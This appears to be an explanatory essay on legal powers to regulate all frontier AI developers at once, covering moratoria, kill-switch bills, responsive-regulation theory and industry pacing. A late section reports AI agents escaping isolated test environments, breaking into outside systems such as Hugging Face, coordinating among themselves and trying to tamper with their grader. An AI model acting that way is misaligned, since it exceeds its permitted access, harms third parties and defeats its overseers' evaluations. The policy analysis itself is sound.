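# Sector-Wide Powers of Compulsion over Frontier AI Developers

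## What is a sector-wide power over AI developers?

A sector-wide power is legal authority to impose a requirement or prohibition on every firm in a defined class, whether or not any of them has broken a rule. In AI policy, the class is usually frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A statute that grants this power can also authorize individual sanctions, which penalize or restrict one named firm for its own breach. Regulators use individual sanctions more often.

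California already has a sanction that applies to individual developers. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Rivals that followed their own frameworks are not affected.

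Suppose the law instead orders every developer above a certain threshold to stop a kind of training. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of a bill that Senator Sanders of Vermont and Representative Casar of Texas unveiled in September 2026, describes something close to this. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has rules and model reviews in place. Casar stressed to reporters that most AI systems would carry on, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But all firms doing advanced development would have to stop on the same day, however careful they were.

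A pause of this kind is a moratorium, a temporary ban on an activity for everyone in a class. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, Congress itself would impose it. A legislature could also authorise a regulator to declare a moratorium later if some condition is met. That kind of law is arguably harder to draft, because an official then decides when the moratorium starts.

### Four distinctions

Arguments about these powers tend to confuse four separate questions: whom the measure addresses, what triggers it, what it is for, and when the authority applies. Only the first determines whether a power is sector-wide.

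An order against one firm names that firm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a dangerous model, but each order would have to identify the developer and the model or models it covers. By contrast, the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence forbids any person or entity, including companies that do not exist yet, to develop or deploy such a system.

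The trigger is the event or finding that must exist before anyone may use a power. It can be a breach or a danger, and a power that needs no breach can still be aimed at a single firm. For example, under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident". One listed incident is conduct by an AI system that its developer or operator never intended and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The order would go to that developer alone, even if it had complied with every rule. A general rule needs no triggering event, only a decision by a legislature or regulator to adopt it.

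The clearest sign of whether a power is meant to punish, prevent or correct is what officials must weigh when they use it. When they set a fine under the Kill Switch Act, they consider culpability, previous violations and good-faith efforts to comply. When they issue an emergency order, the action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, regardless of blame. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must rescind an emergency order once the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. This also suggests prevention, since an offender who reforms does not get a fine back. A corrective order falls between punishment and prevention, because it responds to a breach but ends when the firm has repaired the fault. A measure against a whole class of firms can hardly be punishment unless every member has offended, so its defenders have to justify it as prevention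 or as correction of a fault that all the firms share.

Standing rules and reserve powers differ in when they apply. A standing rule applies from the day it takes effect. A reserve power is one that a legislature grants in advance but that officials may use only if a stated condition is met or milder measures fail. Standing rules that bind everyone are common in regulation, and some, such as speed limits, draw little complaint even from the careful drivers they bind. Reserve authority to halt a whole class of firms at short notice is much more contentious. The regulatory theorists Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite distinguished measures aimed at a single firm, which they arranged in an enforcement pyramid of escalating steps, from those aimed at an industry, which they arranged in a strategy pyramid.

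The table places six common measures on these axes. The entries describe the usual case, and a particular statute may depart from them.

| Measure | Addressee | Trigger | Purpose | Timing | Sector-wide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | One named firm | Breach | Punish | Enforces a standing rule | No |
| Corrective order | One named firm | Breach | Correct | Enforces a standing rule | No |
| Individual emergency order | One named firm or model | Danger, with or without breach | Prevent | Reserve power | No |
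| Identical orders sent to every licensee | Each firm by name, together the whole class | Danger, or a fault that may be common to all | Correct or prevent | Usually a reserve power | In effect |
| General rule | A class, by description | None needed | Prevent | Standing rule | Yes |
| Moratorium | A class, by description | Danger, or the absence of adequate rules | Prevent | Temporary; immediate or held in reserve | Yes |

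Identical orders sent to every firm are hard to classify. Each is an individual order in form, and each firm can contest its own, but together they have the effect of a rule. A regulator can use this method only if it knows who all the firms are and has authority over each of them, so the method suits licensed industries. AI developers in the United States hold no such licence. The Sanders-Casar bill would require companies building advanced AI to hold a federal charter, which they could lose for violating the bill's ban on superintelligence, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A charter system would give the regulator a complete list of companies to send orders to.

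The choice between a rule and an order also changes the procedure. Regulations under the FRONTIER Act would go through the ordinary federal rulemaking process, in which an agency publishes a proposal and takes public comments. An emergency order under the same bill would take effect as soon as the Secretary served it on the developer, who would then have ten days to apply for a hearing. A regulator that wants to act quickly therefore has reason to prefer issuing separate orders to many developers over making a rule.

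### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company at the leading edge of building AI systems that can do many kinds of task, as opposed to one that buys access to such a system and builds a product on it. This definition is too imprecise to determine who must obey an order, so drafters look for something they can measure, usually computing power, spending or revenue.

Computing power means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, the process that sets its internal parameters (its "weights"). SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. According to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, a developer is "large" under that law if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The FRONTIER Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and adds two tiers. A large frontier developer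 has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months; for a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Kill Switch Act instead uses the cost of the computing power, which must exceed $100 million. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

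These tests do not cover the same firms. A laboratory that has trained an enormous model, keeps it in-house and has no customers would fall outside the Kill Switch Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a frontier developer and could be given an emergency order, but it would not have the duties of the large and very large tiers. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would probably apply most widely. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the pause's threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual figure, though the sponsors' summary gives no number.

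Computing power is a disputed basis for deciding which developers the law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for defining coverage by the company instead of the model. Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, which was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ line but could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. This is partly because models of this type improve when they have more computing power to work through a question, which a count of training operations misses. It is also unclear whether the count should include computing power used to generate artificial training data or to try a technique that the developer later abandoned. A company that wants to stay under the line has an incentive to leave both out. Ball and Ramakrishnan also oppose covering a developer only once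 its models show dangerous properties, since developers would then have a motive not to look for them. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about regulation in general and took no position on what duties should follow. The definition seems to matter more for a sector-wide power than for a reporting law. A misplaced line in a reporting law means that some company files a document it needn't have filed, or fails to file one it should, while a misplaced line in a moratorium lets a developer just below it keep training when its competitors have to stop. A spending test would also miss a newcomer that found a cheap way to build something dangerous. That is a reason to write a moratorium around the activity ("no one may train a system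 above this level"), even in a law whose everyday duties attach to companies.

The "sector" is also limited to developers that one government can reach, so a power that covers every developer in the United States can still leave out some important firms abroad. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, have objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, Roll Call reported.

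### A class small enough to list

Training a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of such firms in the United States at five to ten. Frontier training costs would have to fall a long way, or the threshold for coverage would have to be very low, before the class of regulated developers came close in size to the populations that most general rules govern.

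People accept a general rule that burdens the innocent partly because its drafters did not know exactly whom it would burden. There are so few frontier AI developers that anyone drafting a rule for them knows which companies it will burden, and has probably met their chief executives.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the coverage thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Kill Switch Act would go further and require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definition of a covered entity every year. Both provisions look routine, and they are reasonable because computing gets cheaper and old thresholds become outdated. But in an industry of seven firms, each adjustment would come close to a decision about a particular firm. Raising a revenue threshold may exempt one company that everybody can identify, whereas in an industry of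 several thousand firms it would exempt many little-known small companies.

Identical orders to seven companies can also amount to a rule. But a rule for all developers above a threshold applies to an eighth company as soon as it crosses that threshold, while orders to seven named companies don't cover the eighth until the government issues another. How much weight courts give to that difference, and how they treat laws that seem to single out a company, are separate legal questions.

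### Why a kill switch usually stops one firm

The "kill switch" bill that Lieu and Moran introduced on 23 July 2026 is much narrower than a means of turning off all AI. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to a slowdown or shutdown of "an AI system", in the singular. The government would issue an order, and the company would carry it out on its own model. As Anadolu Agency explained, there would be no button in a government building, and officials would have no access to developers' servers. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

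The AI Kill Switch Act has two layers, and only the first is sector-wide. It would require every covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. This standing rule is fairly mild, since a company can comply and go on selling its product. The second layer, an emergency order, is more severe, but it would go only to "the covered entity at issue", meaning the company whose system was involved in the incident.

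The order also differs from a moratorium in what it targets. The actions that the bill lists all concern a model that already exists and is running. The list is not exhaustive, so a Secretary might try to read more into it, but it does not mention training the next model. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is broader, because it covers development and internal use as well as release. It would also extend to later models that the developer derives from the suspended one, and would bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly helps to evade the order, but not an unconnected competitor whose model has the same flaw. To stop that competitor, the Secretary would need a separate order, based on a separate determination that the competitor's own model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In principle the Secretary could cover the whole industry this way, firm by firm, but the evidence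 might not hold up for each firm, particularly if the problem that caused the alarm has so far occurred at only one.

Shutting down a single model could still affect businesses across the economy if enough of them depend on it. Apparently for this reason, the Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require that developers be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. But the businesses affected would be the developer's customers, and other developers could keep training models and might well take on the users who lost access.

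## How do regulators escalate from one firm to a whole industry?

When persuasion fails, a regulator can get tougher with the firm that resisted, or the government can tighten regulation of the whole industry. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) presents each of these responses as a pyramid. The book aimed to settle an old dispute over whether companies obey the law only when they fear punishment or whether persuasion is usually enough. It argues that regulators need both punishment and persuasion, and should choose between them based on how the firm or industry behaves.

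### The enforcement pyramid and tit-for-tat

Officials do most of their enforcement at the base of the enforcement pyramid, where they try to talk a firm into complying. If that fails, they send a warning letter. The next steps are civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The layers narrow towards the top because officials should need the harsher measures less often. Ayres and Braithwaite offered these six steps only as an example, which they thought might suit nursing homes or workplace safety but not banking. They cared more that a regulator should always have a slightly harsher response available.

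Officials move up and down the pyramid by a rule called tit-for-tat. They cooperate while the firm cooperates, punish it when it cheats, and forgive it when it complies again. The political scientist John Scholz derived this rule from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In Scholz's version, the firm wants to keep its regulatory costs low and the regulator wants as much compliance as it can get. If they met only once, a firm interested only in profit would cheat. But they usually meet repeatedly, so a firm that cheats can expect punishment later, and cooperating costs it less. The regulator loses only one round to a habitual cheat, and it avoids expensive litigation against everybody else.

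Many managers also care about things other than profit. In fieldwork on nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, Ayres and Braithwaite found managers who agreed to costly improvements even where the regulator never prosecuted anybody. Officials tend to lose the goodwill of such managers by treating them as crooks, but firms that care only about money exploit officials who never punish anyone. Tit-for-tat suits both kinds of firm. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who had worked on US price control during the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey as long as the threat to the evaders was credible. If he was right, a regulator punishes a few cheats largely to reassure the firms that are already complying.

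### Why a severe sanction might go unused

Ayres and Braithwaite also claimed that the more severe the sanction at the top of the pyramid, the less often a regulator will have to use it. A firm that knows continued refusal can lead to that sanction has reason to take a polite warning seriously. They called such a regulator a "benign big gun".

Their evidence came from a study of 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. For example, the Reserve Bank could take over banks, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. The study acknowledged that it could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than the others. The number of times an agency has used a power doesn't show whether it holds back because firms obey or because its officials are timid or too friendly with the industry.

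A sanction can also be too drastic to be a credible threat. If a broadcasting regulator's only real power is to take a station off the air, it cannot plausibly threaten to do so over a minor breach, because neither politicians nor the public would accept it. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls a set of powers with a large gap above the warning stage a "broken pyramid". The usual remedy is to add intermediate steps. Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007, for example, put compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payment notices between a warning and a prosecution. Such steps also discourage firms from holding out for a more lenient settlement, because the penalties keep rising while they wait.

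Some firms may be too important for any government to shut down. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, give the example of a major utility, whose licence a regulator could never revoke in practice. The regulator could still fine such a firm or issue notices, but its threat to shut the firm down would not be credible. A large AI developer could be in the same position if enough essential services ran on its models. A moratorium on training new models might then be more credible than an order to switch off an existing one, since customers could keep using the models they already had.

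### What the tests found

*Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (Nielsen and Parker, 2009) measured how businesses perceived an agency's reactions and counter-reactions during an investigation. It distinguished tit-for-tat from a "restorative justice" version of responsive regulation, which puts more weight on dialogue and repairing harm. The study found little evidence that tit-for-tat was happening at all. Where it did happen, there was a small amount of evidence that it affected firms' behaviour as the theory predicts, but not their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that restorative justice affected attitudes, but none that it affected behaviour.

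This suggests that regulators find tit-for-tat hard to carry out, or at least to carry out in a way that firms recognise. It is a weak test of whether the strategy works, because there was so little of it to observe.

*The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) used the same survey, which 999 large Australian businesses answered in 2004 and 2005, to examine firms' general opinions of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Businesses that saw the commission as both strong and fair had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better. Seeing it only as a threat had some influence on how they managed compliance. These results support the theory, but only a minority of businesses saw the commission as both strong and fair, and a company's own resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator.

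Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, found that inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, and that firms tended to experience their conduct as more coercive than the inspectors intended. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence, front-line staff need guidance or training to avoid inconsistency and favouritism. One small team could supervise every frontier developer in the United States, which would help with consistency, but a developer could still mistake a friendly inquiry for the start of a prosecution.

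All of these studies concern dealings between an agency and individual firms. They do not show whether a threat against a whole industry works.

### The strategy pyramid

The base of the four-level strategy pyramid is self-regulation. The government negotiates a goal with the industry and lets the industry decide how to reach it. Ayres and Braithwaite preferred this arrangement as long as it worked, because it cost taxpayers and firms the least, but they expected firms to be tempted to abuse it.

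At the next level, enforced self-regulation, each firm must write its own rules, which a public authority ratifies. If the firm fails to enforce them, the state does. California's SB 53 comes close to this, although developers only have to publish their safety frameworks, not get them approved.

Both upper levels are command regulation, in which the government writes the rules. At the third level officials have discretion over punishment, and at the fourth they have none. Ayres and Braithwaite compared the fourth level to an army that burns the bridges behind it. Its enemy knows the army will have to fight because it can't retreat. Baldwin and Black mention a similar US banking statute, which specifies what the federal deposit insurer should do when a bank's capital reaches particular levels.

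This pyramid does not include a moratorium. Even at the top, officials punish only firms that break the rules. As the government moves up the pyramid, the rules control every firm more closely, including those that managed well under the looser system. But the four levels are only an example, and Ayres and Braithwaite suggested other versions, including one that ends in taxes on harm. A legislature could put a moratorium at the top, as the industry-wide equivalent of revoking a firm's licence. It would then also need intermediate measures, such as a pause on one kind of training. Without them, the government could choose only between voluntary promises and a halt to all frontier development, which would be an industry-wide version of the broken pyramid.

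Governments have taken up the strategy pyramid much less than the enforcement pyramid. Scott suggests this is partly because there is less research behind it. He also thinks legislatures may be less expert than agencies, and under more political pressure to pass something that shows they care about a problem. So they often choose rules without properly considering the alternatives.

### When one firm misbehaves and every firm pays

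A firm can avoid punishment under the enforcement pyramid by complying, but under the strategy pyramid it can comply perfectly and still face stricter rules because of what its competitors did. Tit-for-tat depends on a firm controlling how the regulator treats it, and the strategy pyramid takes away that control. A firm that expects its rivals to cheat may decide that its own restraint is pointless.

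Ayres and Braithwaite saw an advantage in this shared risk because it gives firms a reason to police one another. An industry association may advise its members to cooperate with a new requirement because a political backlash could bring in a harsher regime if the requirement fails. Officials can also enlist the association against members that free-ride on others' good conduct. Officials may also find it easier to bluff, because a new regime would cost firms more than a fine and its likelihood is harder to estimate.

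Because there are so few frontier developers, each could probably monitor the others fairly closely. But a small group can also organise to resist regulation, and its best-behaved firm may not have the most influence. Regulators can reduce this problem by treating firms differently even while they threaten the industry. In one of Ayres and Braithwaite's examples, an agency confronts an association over its opposition to a new rule, while cooperating with a member company that already follows the rule. Braithwaite later proposed adding a "pyramid of supports" to the sanctions, in which regulators help leading firms raise their standards and then get the laggards to follow.

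Punishing or restricting firms that have done nothing wrong could also damage the goodwill on which the theory depends. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, explains that coercion is supposed to seem more legitimate when officials have tried dialogue first. A developer that cooperated throughout, then has to stop work because a rival did not, may well feel that cooperation gained it nothing. On Bowles's figures, a regulator that restricts the whole industry to reach the evasive 5 percent also restricts the 20 percent who would have obeyed any rule. If officials had evidence of danger, they might limit the resentment by presenting the measure as a precaution rather than an accusation.

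### Objections to climbing step by step

Baldwin and Black collected the main criticisms of the enforcement pyramid, several of which are more serious when the target is an industry. One is that the regulator may not have time to escalate step by step, and may have to go straight to the upper levels when a risk is potentially catastrophic. Defenders reply that trying persuasion first preserves a sense of fairness, which encourages firms to comply voluntarily. That is a good reply when the first failure is survivable. But tit-for-tat assumes that the regulator can respond after a firm cheats, and it might not get that chance if a frontier model could cause irreversible harm.

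Firms also have mixed motives, and some hardly respond to regulators at all. Industry culture or pressure from competitors may influence them far more, so working up from the mildest measures wastes time and money. According to Baldwin and Black, Braithwaite later revised the theory so that officials still start with negotiation but then match their response to the firm, using deterrence for calculating firms and removing incompetent or irrational ones from the market. Officials can only do this one firm at a time. An industry-wide rule applies equally to virtuous and calculating firms, so a regulator that moves to the strategy pyramid gives up much of its ability to respond to motives. But if competition makes developers cut corners, a rule that binds all of them at once addresses the cause directly, which no sequence of penalties against individual firms would do.

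Resources are another constraint, because a regulator cannot respond to violations it doesn't detect. Baldwin and Black describe English sea fisheries, where inspectors could check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings, and nobody could determine how many infringements they missed. Frontier developers are easier to count than fishing boats, but their activity inside their own data centres may be just as hard to observe. Regulators that share responsibility can also send conflicting signals. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security would both have emergency powers over developers, and one might offer cooperation while the other threatened a shutdown.

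Moving back down is difficult too. Punishment can sour the relationship on which persuasion depends, and a constant threat of punishment can make "voluntary" compliance impossible, as Baldwin and Black point out. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the threat in the background and treating regulation as a series of separate episodes. After an Australian nursing home inspection, for example, the team would not return for a year or two, and both sides could start afresh. An industry-wide rule, by contrast, stays in force until somebody repeals it. A legislature would have to build in an end, perhaps with a sunset clause, under which the rule lapses unless officials renew it.

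The legal scholar Karen Yeung also objects that tit-for-tat is disproportionate, because it treats a firm that causes widespread harm leniently if it cooperates, but may punish an uncooperative firm harshly for something minor. Published guidelines can help, although Baldwin and Black warn that they may also make the system slow and bureaucratic. The problem is worse when regulators act on a whole industry, because the burden on each firm then depends neither on the harm it caused nor on how well it cooperated.

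### Ruling by threat

A government can sometimes get what it wants from an industry without issuing a rule or order. A legislator may warn that a bill will follow unless firms change their practices, which legal scholars call a legislative threat. An agency may hint at new rules or a round of prosecutions, which they call an agency threat. Guy Halfteck has written on legislative threats and Tim Wu on agency threats.

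In Scott's example, British advertisers worried about their credibility after a popular book exposed the industry's techniques in 1957. They set up private regulation and later strengthened it, often with both encouragement and threats of legislation from the government. It is hard to know how much the threats improved advertising, since the advertisers had commercial reasons to act anyway. Governments in Britain and Ireland have also used threats when press self-regulation fell short. Australia has gone further and put the threat into statute, which lets officials replace industry codes with binding standards.

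The main attraction of a ministerial warning is speed. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion in industries where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Frontier AI is an obvious candidate, and a minister can change a warning in an afternoon if it turns out to target the wrong practice.

The objection to threats is that they can let regulators avoid the procedures that would apply to a rule or an order. A developer that changes its plans after a tense private meeting has no proposed rule to comment on and no order to challenge. Its smaller competitors and the public may never learn what the officials asked for. Parker reports a related criticism from Steve Tombs and David Whyte, who argue that negotiated enforcement tends to hide real conflicts between business and the public interest.

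To guard against abuse, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups included in negotiations, rights of appeal to independent courts, and legal limits on the maximum sanctions. But a successful threat makes a firm give in before anyone imposes a sanction, so a right of appeal is little use to it. Scott's suggestion that regulators publish their enforcement policies and activities would help more, provided that the published records covered informal warnings as well as formal action.

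Threats stop working when firms stop believing them. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal said that gaps in the law had made it "a toothless tiger", and newspapers repeated the phrase in their headlines. The tribunal still had severe powers over other matters, but Ayres and Braithwaite wondered whether broadcasters would keep fearing them. Firms are less likely to doubt a reserve power than an informal threat, because the legislature has already granted the authority. The conditions for using it are also public, so a court can decide whether officials have met them.

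## Why bind every developer instead of punishing the one at fault?

An agency that can already fine or stop a careless developer needs another reason to restrict the careful ones. Supporters of sector-wide powers usually give one of two reasons. Some argue that a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so a restraint that every developer would accept may never happen unless the law imposes it. Others argue that several developers may share a fault, so punishing only the firm where it first causes harm leaves the fault in place at the others.

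These arguments justify different measures. Competition could justify a common limit on the pace of development even if no model had ever misbehaved. A shared fault justifies only a requirement to correct it, which can end once every firm has done so.

### Slowing down alone

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged to halt training if a model reached a certain level of capability, unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

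*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's own explanation, which goes beyond lost revenue. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would still consider a delay if it had a "significant lead", or strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models were taking robust safety measures. In both cases, a delay would hurt the company less than usual.

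This reasoning is convenient for a company that wants to keep training, but it does fit the prisoner's dilemma, with carrying on while the others slow down as the equivalent of cheating. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the developers' position in those terms.

Anthropic's later conduct is evidence against the strongest version of the argument. In November 2026 it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new leading model for research to improve the next generation, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). So a developer can slow down alone, at least for a while. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's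 *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic was also better placed than most developers to take them. Two months earlier, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had described it as the firm winning the race. Competition probably rules out long or open-ended pauses by a single developer, but not short ones by the leader.

### What developers asked of government

The developers' statements of 2026 made quite different requests of government, though commentators tend to treat them as a single call for a slowdown. The February policy change made no request of government, although Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulatory input. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reported that in June Amodei wanted the US government to have authority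 over individual models, allowing it to block or reverse the release of any that failed mandatory safety tests.

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Their reason, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarised it, was that no single company or country could slow things down alone. This is the competition argument applied to countries as well as companies. The signers did not ask for a pause, or for any new power over a company. The blogger thezvi, who strongly endorsed the request, read it in *Frontier Lab Employee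 Open Letter* as a call to prepare mechanisms for later use.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, asked for much more, in three steps:

- Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors.
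- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Only the request about evaluators was for a mandate that would bind every developer from the start. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes another passage, in which Amodei, who did not want to halt training, calls regulating all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

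*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into principles for legislation. Some are standing rules for every frontier developer, such as a duty to assess risks before training begins. Another would make developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Others would let regulators block a particular model, for instance one whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still considered a pause on AI development infeasible and undesirable.

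AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, as its first and simplest option, a mandatory, temporary pause on improving frontier models at US companies, including models they use only internally. To enforce it, the government could make companies use all their computing power to run existing models, leaving none for training new ones.

### Would a law remove the race?

The competition argument works only if developers would prefer that everyone slowed down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Public agreement required little of them, so it is weak evidence of what they would accept.

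*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap in capability between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In some conditions both players pause, and in others both race. Sometimes both would rather pause, but each fears that the other won't. The leader may also pause while the laggard races to catch up.

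The article applies the model to the United States and China. Applied instead to two developers in one country, it suggests when a law would help. Developers that would pause anyway don't need one. Those that only distrust each other would comply willingly once they were sure their rivals would too, and reliable inspection might be enough to assure them. If both would rather race, a law has to overcome determined evasion by both. If the laggard would sprint, the law mainly restrains the laggard, which gives the leader a selfish reason to want it.

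Developers could also agree among themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop certain work when evaluations find dangerous capabilities in a model. The versions rely respectively on public pressure, a collective agreement, a shared auditor and a legal requirement. The collective versions may be illegal in the United States. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent such a pact. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, suggests that officials should ask whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A pact to build weaker models more slowly would have trouble passing that test. A statute largely avoids the problem because each developer is obeying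 the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

A national law can't bind rivals abroad, however. Anthropic argued in February that the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and some of those developers may be in countries that have no such law. Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on AI chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. Critics also say that Anthropic has helped to create the race it wants the law to slow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the company's own drive towards superintelligence induces others to join in. This criticism is fair, but if it is right, it strengthens the case for a common limit.

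### One fault in several firms

A common-cause failure is one fault that affects several firms because they share a method, supplier or component. In the nuclear industry, for example, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and did not suffer serious damage. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. Fining Davis-Besse would not have protected Three Mile Island, but an instruction to every plant with that type of reactor might have prevented the accident.

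Were the AI incidents of 2026 of this kind? In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards. The agents used a configuration error to get out of their isolated environment, coordinated through a shared noticeboard and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them, according to Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Models from Meta and Google reportedly got into outside systems too, in tests involving the same firm, Irregular, which developers hire to test their models' security.

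Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. This is a sensible precaution, but it assumes the incident had a cause common to all of those companies, and there are at least three possible causes.

A shared supplier is one possible explanation. If the fault in the Meta and Google cases lay in a test environment that Irregular had set up, one mistake affected two developers. But Irregular's involvement in both cases doesn't prove that it was to blame. Each developer may have misconfigured its own systems, in which case the overlap may be a coincidence. A shared tester also cannot explain every case, since The American Conservative describes OpenAI's test as internal.

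A more likely candidate is a shared practice of giving models tasks that involved hacking, in environments that turned out to have access to the outside world. The configuration errors at OpenAI and Anthropic fit this description, though they could be separate mistakes that happened to look alike. The difference would matter to a court deciding liability, but a regulator could reasonably respond in either case with one rule on how every developer must isolate such tests.

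The most serious possibility is that the fault lies in how developers train their models. Training that rewards a model for completing tasks might also teach it to treat security barriers as obstacles to get around, and better isolation would hide that tendency without removing it. The attempt to tamper with the grader is hard to explain as a configuration error, so it is some evidence of a deeper problem at OpenAI. The other break-ins are weaker evidence, since a model told to hack a practice target may attack a real one because it can't tell them apart.

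The timing of the disclosures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic's cases went back to April, but it disclosed them only after the attack on Hugging Face became public. Developers may have found more incidents that summer partly because they had started looking for them.

This evidence supports a sector-wide rule on isolating tests more strongly than a moratorium on training. It also shows a gap in the usual definitions of who the law should cover. If a testing firm's environment did turn out to be the common fault, the quickest remedy would be an order to that firm, but a power that applies only to frontier developers would not cover a testing firm that trains no frontier models of its own.

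### When a threat is enough

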